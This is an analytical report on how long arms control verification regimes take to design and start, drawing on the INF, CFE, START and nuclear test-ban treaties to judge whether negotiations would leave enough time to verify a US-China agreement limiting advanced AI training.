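# How long treaty verification takes to set up, and whether negotiations leave enough time to design it

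## Verification, the stages of a treaty, and the question of time

Verification is the part of an arms control agreement that lets each party check that the others are complying. Few governments will give up something they value, such as missiles or a class of chemicals, on a rival's word alone. They therefore also agree on how to check, including which sites inspectors may enter, what data each side hands over, and whether anyone may jam satellites. An agreement's verification regime consists of these measures and the rules, equipment and staff needed to carry them out.

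No verification regime detects every violation, and negotiators do not demand one that does. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), sets out the usual test, which is whether the parties have a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to act on it. Even an accurate check fails this test if it comes too late for the parties to respond.

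The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) lists five components of verification: the treaty's language, the monitoring that collects data, the analysis that sorts it, the evaluation in which political leaders decide whether the findings amount to a violation, and the resolution of any dispute that follows. Verification requires setting up all five, not just the cameras and inspectors, because sensor readings are of no use until someone has learned to interpret them.

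### Five ways of checking

Most regimes start from declarations, in which a party reports what it has and where. Under a treaty that cuts troops by a tenth each year, for instance, a state might declare 35,000 soldiers at first and a lower figure each year after. Declarations are useful even when they are dishonest, because specific claims are easier to disprove. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that if Russia lists its missiles base by base, inspectors can disprove the list at a single base, whereas they would have to know about many bases to disprove a national total.

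National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which it uses to check another state's compliance without entering its territory. The standard example is a satellite that counts missile silos. The parties can agree to make this monitoring easier. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, each side had to open the roofs of its silos on request so that the other's satellites could observe the inside.

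In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit a site for a limited time. The work is often simple. Baker describes inspectors who count missiles and measure them with a tape. A baseline inspection is a first visit to check the numbers and locations that a party has declared.

Continuous monitoring keeps people or instruments at one place permanently. The United States and the Soviet Union each posted 30 monitors to live beside missile assembly plants in the other's territory, where they checked any outgoing load big enough to hide a banned missile.

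Sensor networks monitor a whole region or the whole planet. About 300 stations around the world are designed to detect acoustic waves and airborne particles from a nuclear explosion, and analysts use the readings to locate the explosion.

These methods differ greatly in how much they depend on a treaty. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the United States and Russia would run their satellites and radars with or without an agreement, because they want the intelligence. On-site inspections happen only under a treaty. A government that can rely on its own satellites therefore has almost nothing to wait for, but one that needs inspectors in a rival's buildings has to wait until the rival agrees to let them in.

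### The dates in a treaty's life

Six dates matter for timing, and each of the first five opens an interval that ends at the next.

| Date | What happens | Interval that begins |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | A government puts forward the idea of an agreement | Preliminary period |
| Start of formal talks | Delegations begin to negotiate a text | Negotiating period |
| Signature | Governments sign the agreed text | Ratification period |
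| Entry into force | The treaty becomes legally binding on its parties | Start-up period |
| First inspection | Inspectors make their first visit under the treaty | Build-up period |
| Full operation | The whole planned regime works | None |

A treaty often enters into force some time after it is signed. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a signature that is subject to ratification does not bind the state to the treaty, but it does oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound later, by ratifying, which gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Treaties with many parties commonly enter into force only after a fixed number of states have ratified. Some also require ratification by particular states, any of which can then delay entry into force for all.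 The parties can agree to apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force.

Each verification measure also has its own operational date, the day someone first uses it for its purpose. Satellites may already be monitoring on the day a treaty is signed, while on-site inspections begin later. Verification of a single treaty therefore has several valid start dates, and anyone comparing treaties has to choose one kind and use it consistently.

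The table has no row for design time, which runs from the start of serious work on a measure to an agreed, tested procedure. Design time is not tied to the diplomatic calendar. Scientists may start on a measurement problem years before formal talks, or the parties may sign first and work out the procedure afterwards. Whether negotiations leave enough time for verification depends on how much of the design time overlaps with the negotiating period and how much remains after it ends.

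### Rules, technology and organisation

Setting up a regime takes three kinds of work, which respond differently to haste.

Diplomats and lawyers negotiate which items the treaty limits, how much notice inspectors must give, which rooms they may enter and which instruments they may carry. Each delegation will probably have to accept at home whatever it demands of others. A frightened or determined government can speed up the negotiations by making concessions.

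Engineers and scientists develop the technology. The relevant interval here is lead time, the time needed to develop, test, produce and install a device. More money can shorten it only up to a point, because extra funding can't speed up a test that has to run for a year.

Officials build the organisation by hiring and training inspectors, setting up a secretariat and a secure way to handle data, and finding a budget. For large multilateral treaties, a temporary preparatory commission often does this work between signature and entry into force.

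Much of this can happen at the same time. Research on detection can start before there is a treaty text, as it did for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A Group of Scientific Experts helped devise that treaty's monitoring system both before and during the negotiations, and technical work continued after they ended. According to the biographical note in Dahlman's *Verification*, an essay for UNIDIR, Ola Dahlman chaired the group up to 1996 and then spent ten years heading the working group on verification at the treaty's preparatory commission.

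Other steps must happen in order. A state cannot declare its treaty-limited items until the negotiators have defined them, and inspectors cannot confirm a declaration until the state has made it. Engineers can build a prototype of inspection equipment early but cannot fix its final specification until the parties decide what it may reveal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed inspectors to X-ray missile canisters, but only at a resolution too coarse to show the design of the missile inside. The lawyers could not write that rule until someone knew what the machine could detect, and the machine then had to be set to comply with the rule.

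Verification also affects which limits negotiators choose. The same treaty banned its whole class of missiles partly because, as UNIDIR explains, inspectors can verify a total ban more easily than a small permitted number. When negotiators change the scope in this way, they may save the engineers a great deal of work or make work they have already done useless.

The order of the work affects how long verification takes to set up. In a hypothetical case, delegations need two years to agree the rules, engineers need three years to develop a sensor, and crews need one more year to install it after both groups have finished. The sensor is running after four years if the delegations and engineers start together, but after six if the engineers wait for the rules.

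### Guest's assumption

Any forecast of an AI agreement makes an assumption about how long verification takes to set up, even if the forecast doesn't mention it. In 2023 Oliver Guest, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, studied how likely the United States and China were to agree on limits to the training of advanced AI, and how quickly. He considered an agreement that would prohibit training runs highly likely to produce powerful AI systems that do not share human aims. Verification would focus on AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, and would use mechanisms built into the chips, on-site inspections and dedicated institutions.

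Guest's rough estimate was that it would take about four years to get from widespread alarm about AI to a signed text. He expected little delay after that, and gave a chance of around 70% that within six months of signature the agreement would be either completely in force or mostly followed informally. He reasoned that governments that had come to fear a catastrophe would want the protective measures quickly. They would informally commit to them almost at once, and might start carrying them out during the talks to show good faith.

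Guest allowed that there could be a substantial delay after signature, probably because the countries did not trust each other enough to proceed without rigorous verification, and because that verification was complex and so slow to set up. He gave this possibility less weight because he assumed that the negotiations would allow enough time to work out the details of verification. In the footnote where he explained this assumption, he also admitted that, although he had collected reference classes for the length of negotiations, he had not looked at any for "how long it generally takes to establish verification measures". A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to the present one for their durations to serve as a first estimate.

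The admission is to his credit, and the 70% is a more modest claim than it may look, because a country can follow an agreement before anyone can check that it does. But the exception closely resembles the case he was forecasting. He chose the United States and China partly because their relationship is adversarial, he described the verification as extensive, and he thought AI was somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons. It is odd to treat low trust and complex verification as an unlucky combination when both are present from the start.

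He may still be right, since adversaries have designed complicated regimes before, perhaps comfortably within the negotiating period. The argument from motivation is strongest where verification is mostly a matter of rules, which motivated delegations can settle quickly, and weaker where it depends on technology that does not yet exist. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn that "substantial time is needed for testing and implementation". They argue that there may not be enough time if development starts only once the risks are acute, so work on mechanisms that must be developed in sequential steps should begin early.

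Negotiators also need experience, which they cannot gain by hurrying. When the United States and Russia negotiated New START, the 2010 successor to START I, both delegations included people who had served as inspectors under the older treaty, and they had 15 years of practice to build on. Baker finds that all the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control succeeded weaker ones. An AI agreement would have no weaker predecessor unless governments built one first. Baker recommends that they do this and that they develop secure, affordable ways to check AI chips while protecting the users' secrets.

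Diplomacy between the two countries has so far been more limited. Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the new dialogue would meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then described it as established, with a channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a mechanism for reporting incidents but no talks on comprehensive AI governance.

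Even a warning channel, which needs no inspectors or new chips, would have to be set up in stages. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff.

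### What happens when verification is late

Disagreement over verification can delay a treaty, because states that find the proposed measures too uncertain, intrusive or expensive are much less likely to accept the rest of the text. But long delays are poor evidence of how much time verification takes to design, because states can also use objections to verification to stall a treaty they don't want. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification*, a chapter of a university thesis, gives the example of the talks on reducing conventional forces in Central Europe, which produced nothing for thirteen years. The Soviet Union had no interest in giving up its advantage there, and insisted on verifying the ceilings only with satellites and other national technical means, which then seemed impossible. Better sensors might have removed that obstacle, but probably not the Soviet Union's reluctance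 to give up its advantage.

UNIDIR observes that when time runs short at the end of a negotiation, delegations sometimes postpone agreement on the details until the treaty's implementation or the preparations for it. This can make a treaty easier to conclude, but it can also put its implementation at risk. Part of the design then happens after signature, when the delegations have less leverage over one another and the public has stopped watching.

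A treaty can also go unverified for years even when its procedures are fully written. In 1985 SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described treaties on nuclear testing that had been signed but not ratified, leaving their most novel provisions untested. These included exchanges of geological and seismic data and observers at peaceful nuclear explosions. The two governments that signed the treaties lost both the checks and the practice, which might have taught them a good deal about how to verify a complete test ban.

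For AI, a slow start to verification may also make a pause harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that pause frontier AI development while the supply of computing power keeps growing. The more computing power a cheater has, the sooner its secret project reaches the frozen frontier and the less time the other side has to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds until month 18.9 of the pause, or until month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved. These figures depend on the example's assumptions and are not a forecast. But if the real timeline were close to the first figure, a verification regime that took two years to set up would begin inspections after the pause had stopped being worth keeping.

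## Missile and conventional-force treaties: verification negotiated with the limits

The missile treaties of the late Cold War and after best support Guest's assumption. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, negotiated the inspection rules alongside the limits on weapons and signed both together. Inspections still began between seven months and more than three and a half years after signature. The table gives the commonly cited dates for four treaties, including the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), in which 22 states capped their tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons.

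| Treaty | Formal talks begin | Signature | Entry into force | First inspections | Signature to first inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | 7 months |
| CFE | March 1989 | November 1990 | July 1992 (provisional) | July 1992 | 20 months |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | March 1995 | 43 months |
| New START | Spring 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | April 2011 | 12 months |

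The last column does not measure how long verification took to prepare. The Soviet Union broke up within five months of signing START I, and the treaty was then delayed while Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan settled who would take on the Soviet obligations. The CFE Treaty was also held up while the new states divided the Soviet Union's share of the permitted weapons. The INF Treaty is a better test of preparation time, because both governments wanted it to start quickly and an official history follows the American preparations almost week by week.

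### How on-site inspection became acceptable

American negotiators proposed on-site inspection to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years before they got it, as Harahan recounts in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the US inspection agency. During that time, the two governments accepted inspections in Antarctica and outer space, but not on their own territory. For SALT I, the 1972 missile agreement, they relied entirely on national technical means.

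In the Stockholm Document of September 1986, 35 states agreed to let one another inspect large military exercises. An inspection team had only four members, but the host state could not refuse it. States carried out five inspections in 1987, the first year, including one by the United States.

The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It provided for more than 340 inspections in its first full year and was the first treaty to allow American inspectors on Soviet soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

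The negotiating period formally lasted six years. For most of that time, there was little use in drafting rules for American inspectors inside Soviet missile bases, because the Soviet government would not have admitted them. Serious joint work on the rules probably took no more than the last year or two.

Toivanen (2017), in *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, found that the verification approaches used in the INF Treaty existed before anyone raised the subject in the talks, so they were available once the politics shifted. This early research had an important effect, but only after what Toivanen calls "a period of latency". One example is *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, which J. C. Baker, Hart and Doherty wrote for the US Defense Nuclear Agency under a contract from 1983, the year the Soviet delegation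 walked out of the talks.

Toivanen's study covers a single treaty, and it came from a weapons laboratory, which has an interest in showing that early research pays off. But its chronology is hard to dispute. At least some of the design work for INF verification took place years before the two governments could negotiate about it, so counting from the start of serious negotiations understates how long the design took.

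### What the negotiators settled late or left out

The treaty had 17 articles, a protocol on destroying the missiles, another on inspections, and a memorandum that listed every missile and site. The inspection protocol covered five types of visit. Inspectors checked the declared numbers in baseline inspections during a 60-day window, watched missiles being destroyed in elimination inspections, and confirmed in closeout inspections that a base had ceased all missile activity. Each side could also inspect at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Under portal monitoring, each could post the resident monitors described earlier outside one factory in the other's territory.

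Portal monitoring was the most demanding of the five, and its final form resulted from a late Soviet disclosure. Harahan writes that during the last negotiations the Soviet delegation declared it would go on assembling a missile with a stage "outwardly similar" to one in a banned missile. This was the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted and that the Soviet Union built at Votkinsk, in the same plant that had assembled the banned SS-20. The United States therefore obtained the right to watch the plant's gates around the clock, and the Soviet Union obtained the same right at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

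Both delegations deliberately left some practical matters out of the text, such as flight call signs, visas and the format of official messages. Experts from the two countries discussed these after signature, in three rounds of technical talks in Moscow, Washington and Vienna between March and May 1988. They resolved more than a hundred issues, 46 in Moscow. They standardised the cameras and measuring equipment, decided where aircraft could refuel, and agreed that an inspector could carry a notebook, a flashlight and a compass. The two countries had to negotiate separately, point by point, over housing for the resident inspectors and the installation of their monitoring systems.

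The talks also revealed more serious doubts about how the Soviet Union would interpret the treaty once it was in force, and the US Senate put off its final debate until the two governments had settled them. In May 1988 they exchanged diplomatic notes that clarified nine issues and became part of the official treaty documents. The Soviet Union still had a reason to give clear answers after signing because the Senate had not yet voted. UNIDIR's warning that delegations lose leverage over one another once they have signed therefore did not apply here.

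### Building an inspection agency in seven months

In late 1987, as the delegations were finishing the text of the INF Treaty, the United States had no organisation that could carry out the inspections. Colin Powell, the president's national security adviser, asked the military for a small task force to plan one. Ten officers began work at the start of December, a week before Gorbachev arrived in Washington to sign. Their leader, General Eugene Daniel, remembered having "no structure, just an operational concept embedded in the INF Treaty".

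The task force first had to decide where the new body belonged, and it recommended the Defense Department, which had 3.3 million people to draw on. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was an obvious alternative, but it had 188 staff, and Daniel's team concluded that it would have to borrow people from the Defense Department anyway. Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988. Its first director, General Roland Lajoie, started on 1 February, and about 40 staff reported to a vacant office a week later.

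The agency's planners thought they might have less than 90 days to prepare for inspections. Some experts expected the treaty to enter into force by 1 April, which would have allowed inspections from 1 May. Early estimates were for up to 400 people, an annual budget of over $120 million, and field offices in the United States, Western Europe and Japan. By mid-March the agency had picked 200 inspectors, many of them Russian linguists or officers who had served with missile units. Lajoie had no time for a full training programme or detailed guidance, so he chose team leaders whose judgement he trusted.

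From 7 April the agency rehearsed inspections at all 31 American missile sites in the United States and Europe. Two of Lajoie's senior officers had asked for a postponement because several team leaders were unavailable, but he refused. In the rehearsals, inspectors spoke only Russian to their escorts and followed the treaty's procedures exactly. One of the escorts, Lt. Colonel Robert Yablonski, later said it had been in the country's interest to make its mistakes before the real inspections began.

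The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May by 93 votes to 5. Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the ratification documents in Moscow on 1 June, and inspections could begin 30 days later. The inspectors therefore had two months more than they had feared, and many of the rehearsals took place during that extra time, in May.

The United States built almost its entire inspection organisation between the INF Treaty's signature in 1987 and its entry into force. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), an otherwise careful history written partly by former negotiators, obscures this interval by mistakenly giving 1987 as the year the treaty entered into force.

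The agency could move this fast partly because the work was simple. Inspectors would carry tape measures, flashlights, scales and cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*, published in the days before the treaty entered into force. The armed forces also already had most of what the agency needed, including interpreters, missile specialists and aircraft. The Soviet Union had to set up a new body too, under the Defence Ministry, according to the Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Third countries also had to consent. Many of the missiles were based in allied countries such as West Germany and Czechoslovakia, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out that a bilateral treaty alone did not allow inspectors to enter those bases.

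### What was still missing after July 1988

Inspections of the missile bases began on schedule, and in August Lajoie led a team to the Kapustin Yar test range to watch the first destruction of a Soviet missile, as he reported in *The INF Treaty*. Monitoring at the Votkinsk arms factory took much longer to set up, because neither country had ever let foreign inspectors watch an arms factory day and night and the planners had no experience to draw on. Every arrangement was also reciprocal, so Soviet inspectors could expect in Utah whatever the Americans asked for at Votkinsk.

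According to the agency's history, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, ordinary inspection teams took turns at the plant for the first six weeks, changing every 15 days. The contractors who would operate the permanent monitoring equipment arrived only in mid-August. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, another part of the history, records that the American commander and the plant's officials were still discussing construction schedules and technical data on the equipment. The inspectors' dormitories were still under construction in the spring of 1989.

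The treaty had created a Special Verification Commission, in which the two governments could resolve disputes and improve the procedures. During the first year, problems at Votkinsk went from the site to the two governments and then to the commission in Geneva. On 21 December 1989 the two ambassadors signed a Memorandum of Agreement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' edition, it covered communications, the destruction of missiles, and provisions for each type of inspection. It also authorised the equipment at the two factories. This was two years after the treaty was signed and almost eighteen months after inspectors had started work.

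The last piece was CargoScan, an X-ray machine meant to show which missile was inside a canister. The treaty permitted the SS-25 and banned the SS-20, but a canister big enough for an SS-25 could also hide an SS-20, so inspectors could not tell which was inside by measuring the canister. Inspectors attached a cable that pulled each missile railcar through the machine, which produced an image of the missile at the deliberately coarse resolution the treaty allowed.

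CargoScan was the only element of the verification regime to fall behind schedule, according to the Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, partly because the machine was technically complex and partly because the two sides took so long to agree on its details. In March 1990 they disagreed about whether it was ready to use, and the dispute peaked when a missile left the plant. They resolved it with technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns without altering what the machine could do under the agreement. CargoScan was working by the end of that month.

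Inspectors with tape measures began work seven months after the treaty was signed, but the X-ray machine, CargoScan, did not start operating until about 27 months after signature. The treaty survived the delay and lasted until 2019. In the meantime, though, the Americans lacked the only device that could show what was inside a canister at Votkinsk, the plant where they were most worried about a hidden missile. The treaty guaranteed monitoring there for only three years, though it could continue for up to thirteen. If monitoring had ended after three, CargoScan would have been in use for little more than a year.

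### START I and the conventional-forces treaty

START I dealt with long-range nuclear weapons, and its negotiators could watch the INF inspections while they worked. In the spring of 1988, senior American officials were already telling Congress that the INF Treaty was a precursor to a larger agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, later examined the INF experience for lessons while the START talks continued. By May 1991, less than five years after the Stockholm Document, the office's *Verification Technologies* described on-site inspection as a regular feature of arms control agreements. Baker notes that the two countries tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to the long-range missiles on which their security depended more.

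By the time the negotiators signed, they had a 74-page Inspection Protocol and what Mayhew and colleagues judge to be by far the most detailed verification regime up to that point. The regime followed an approach that negotiators had worked out during the 1980s, in which each side tracks every missile, bomber or launcher from the day it is first counted until it is destroyed or converted. The parties regularly exchange data on all of them. Inspectors check a selection at short notice, and the risk of inspection discourages false entries.

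START I is poor evidence of how quickly such a complicated regime can start, because the politics of the Soviet breakup delayed it for more than three years. The delay gave the On-Site Inspection Agency time to prepare. It grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, as Harahan writes in an encyclopedia entry, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, though it was preparing for several new agreements at once. The first inspections began within three months of START I's entry into force. The agency would have had a much harder time if it had been forced to start in the autumn of 1991.

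The CFE Treaty used a similar combination of data exchanges and inspections, but among 22 states. The negotiators finished in 20 months, which is fast for so large a group. The parties applied the treaty provisionally from July 1992, before all of them had ratified it, and inspectors started work at once. This saved about four months, since the treaty entered fully into force that November.

### Why New START was quick

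New START took about a year to negotiate, and inspections began a year after signature, roughly two years in all. The delegations could work from START I, deciding which of its rules to keep, drop or simplify. They could also draw on the former inspectors described earlier, who knew which rules had caused trouble in practice.

Having only two parties also helped. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* They found that the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases under bilateral treaties. Treaties with many parties rely on international institutions in 47.4% of cases, since hundreds of mutual inspections would be difficult to coordinate. The United States and Russia did not have to found an organisation, agree on its budget or choose its director. Each could send inspectors from a national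 agency that had done the same job for years.

The United States and Russia did not have New START ready when START I expired in December 2009. Their presidents signed it four months later, and the first inspections under it took place in April 2011. For 16 months, neither country could inspect the other's long-range missiles. Both countries were experienced, had an earlier treaty text to copy, and had known about the deadline for 15 years. A first agreement between less experienced parties is unlikely to go faster.

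New START's single year of negotiation is not a good estimate of design time either. Much of what the delegations agreed in 2010 had been drafted, used and corrected over two decades, starting with the INF Treaty. Listing New START in a reference class with a design time of one year would count only the last revision.

### Whether the negotiating period was long enough

Guest's forecast allowed six months from signature for an AI agreement to enter into force or gain informal compliance. Of these four treaties, only the INF Treaty entered into force that quickly, a week short of six months after signature. New START took ten months, and the other two took far longer, though mainly because the Soviet Union broke up.

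The forecast could still hold if governments complied with a treaty informally, but they are much less likely to admit a rival's officers to their bases informally than to refrain from building missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to observe SALT II, the 1979 successor to SALT I, although the United States never ratified it. They intended to verify it only with national technical means, which were already operating. None of the four treaties in the table had baseline inspections before it took legal effect.

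For most of the rules, the INF record supports Guest's assumption that negotiators have time to work out the details of verification. The delegations wrote a workable inspection protocol during the talks, and most of what they left out was small enough to settle in the following six months. The United States built its inspection organisation after signature, during ratification. The assumption fails for the X-ray machine. Building it, getting the other side to accept it and making it work in a Russian railway yard took more than two years after signature, even though both governments wanted the treaty to succeed.

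Verification for the missile treaties was also fairly easy to design because they concentrated on missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and hard to hide. Inspectors might count the warheads on a deployed missile, but the treaties did not cover stored warheads. Mayhew and colleagues attribute this to military priorities, since a warhead in storage is of no use in a surprise attack. The omission spared inspectors the considerably harder task of examining warheads without learning how they worked. An AI agreement that depended on new mechanisms inside chips would be more like CargoScan than the tape measure, and these treaties give no reason to think that the negotiating period is long enough to design such mechanisms.

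### The end of New START

New START's verification regime, which had taken so long to develop, ended in stages. The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. They extended the treaty by five years in 2021, but its terms allowed no second extension. The European Leadership Network, in *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026), sees little evidence that they made much effort to replace it. During the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended inspections and stopped sending notifications, as CBS News reported in *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the right to 18 inspections a year and the twice-yearly exchange of data, which Straight Arrow News describes in *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*.

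In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's numerical limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not responded when the treaty expired. He instead called for experts to work on a new and improved treaty. *The End of New START and What's Next?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) found no active negotiations in the month the treaty expired, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two sides had agreed to keep talking and to develop a successor.

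A future delegation can still copy the documents, but the experience is disappearing because American and Russian inspectors had not visited each other's bases for almost six years when New START expired. The comparable gap before New START was 16 months, short enough for the same people to return to the same work. Mayhew and colleagues warn that the lack of progress may leave future negotiators less capable. Their project held a three-day workshop to pass on some of what former negotiators know to 25 diplomats, officers and policymakers. The workshop was sensible, but it could not replace the experience gained from fifteen years of inspections.

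How long a replacement would take depends on what it limits and who joins. If the United States and Russia revived the 2010 limits, they could probably reuse most of the old procedures and might again need about two years, plus time to train new inspectors. The Trump administration wants a more ambitious agreement and maintains that arms control is impossible without China, which was not a party to START I or New START. If China joined, the old rules would need revision for three parties, one of which would have no experience of this kind of inspection. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage, or required inspectors to confirm that an object was a genuine warhead, would need procedures that neither START I nor New START contained.

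## Nuclear test bans: measurement science before and after signature

Verifying a nuclear test ban depends on measurement science, which the missile treaties mostly did not need. Missile inspectors count objects that stay where they are, but the parties to a test ban have to judge an explosion that lasts a fraction of a second, deep underground and perhaps thousands of kilometres from their nearest instrument. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974 and agreed on a workable way to check it only in 1990. For the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, scientists started work 18 years before the negotiators did, and the monitoring network is still unfinished.

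### The threshold treaty and the yield dispute

The two governments agreed in the spring of 1974 to seek further limits on testing and had the threshold treaty by July, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side would monitor the other's tests with its own seismometers.

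Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude, a logarithmic measure of how strongly the ground moves at distant stations. The relation is roughly:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and b is a slope of about 0.75. The trouble came from the constant a, which depends on the rock around the explosion and beneath the test site. American seismologists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the site absorbs much of the signal. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is colder and lets more of the signal through, so an explosion of the same yield produces a larger magnitude there.

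If the two sites differ by 0.35 of a magnitude unit, which is a typical estimate, reading a Soviet test off the Nevada curve without correcting for the difference overstates its yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three. A permitted explosion of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440 kilotons.

American analysts knew about the effect and corrected for it, but they disagreed about the size of the correction, which determined whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating. The Reagan administration reported likely violations, while many seismologists outside the government thought the largest Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. A few Soviet explosions of known yield would have narrowed the disagreement. The treaty provided for an exchange of this data, but only on ratification, and the United States was holding back ratification because it lacked confidence in the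 verification. Sceptics in Washington would not have trusted yields reported by the Soviet Union and wanted an American instrument at the test site.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1987, senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats with the problem. The two sides decided to settle it with experiments in which each could check the accuracy of the other's methods, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to this at their December 1987 summit, according to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). Scientists from both countries measured the first explosion, in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

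The American method, called CORRTEX, avoids the seismic problem by measuring the explosion from a few metres away. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and an instrument at the surface sends pulses down it to track how quickly it shortens. This gives the speed of the shock wave, from which physicists calculate the yield. According to a 1988 paper hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States insisted on the right to measure every Soviet test above 50 kilotons this way.

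On the day of the second explosion, the White House announced, in a statement also held by the Reagan Library, that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive. That was quick for a scientific conclusion, and the administration had been promoting the method.

The seismic result was more informative. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, Sykes and Ekstrom used calibration curves derived before the experiment to estimate the Semipalatinsk explosion at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. Their uncertainty was a factor of 1.28 at 68% confidence, or about 88 to 145 kilotons. They concluded that the comparison supported earlier findings that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit.

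Sykes had argued for years that the Soviet Union was complying, so he was not a neutral judge, and one explosion is a small sample. But the on-site measurements provided an independent check on his figure. The distant seismometers, which American officials considered inadequate, had produced almost the same result as the cable those officials were demanding.

### How much of the sixteen years was science

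The two governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, almost sixteen years after signing the treaty. Each side gained the right to take cable measurements at the other's site for any test planned above 50 kilotons. Each could also carry out inspections and use seismic stations in the other's territory. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the experiment made the protocol possible, which in turn allowed ratification. The treaty entered into force in December 1990.

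Joint work accounts for only a small part of this time. The first explosion came eight months after the summit, and the protocol took about 22 more months to finish. The total, two and a half years, is a fair estimate of how long joint design takes when both governments want a result.

The science improved during the other thirteen years, and an experiment in 1975 would have used cruder equipment and poorer seismic calibrations. Still, it is hard to believe that the state of the science prevented one. In 1976 the two governments signed a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which already provided for observers with measuring cables at some large blasts. A decade later, private American scientists and the Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow ran three seismic stations around Semipalatinsk and fired three large chemical explosions to study how the waves travelled. This was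 possible because Gorbachev's government let the Americans in. Earlier Soviet governments had resisted foreign instruments at their weapon tests, and the Reagan administration had little wish to limit American testing further.

The delay made the protocol almost useless for its main purpose. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, two months before the treaty entered into force, so the United States never used the right it had negotiated to measure a Soviet test.

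### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva acted on a Swedish proposal and set up the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could share seismic data. The group later helped devise the CTBT's monitoring system. It had no authority to negotiate, which probably helped it survive the years when governments could not agree to talk about a ban, because its members could keep working on stations and data formats without committing anyone to anything.

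It tested its ideas in three large trials. In the first, in late 1984, 37 countries sent in short summaries of the signals recorded at about 75 stations, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. The summaries didn't give analysts enough information to tell which signals belonged to the same event. In the second trial, in the spring of 1991, participants also exchanged the full recordings, and four experimental data centres processed them in parallel. Reconciling the four centres' results was cumbersome, and the stations varied too much in quality.

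The third trial began in January 1995 with a simpler design, in which a core network of high-quality stations sent data continuously to a single centre near Washington. The treaty negotiations were under way by then, so the diplomats in Geneva were writing rules for a system they could watch running. The group could not have run all the trials at once, because each one changed the design of the next.

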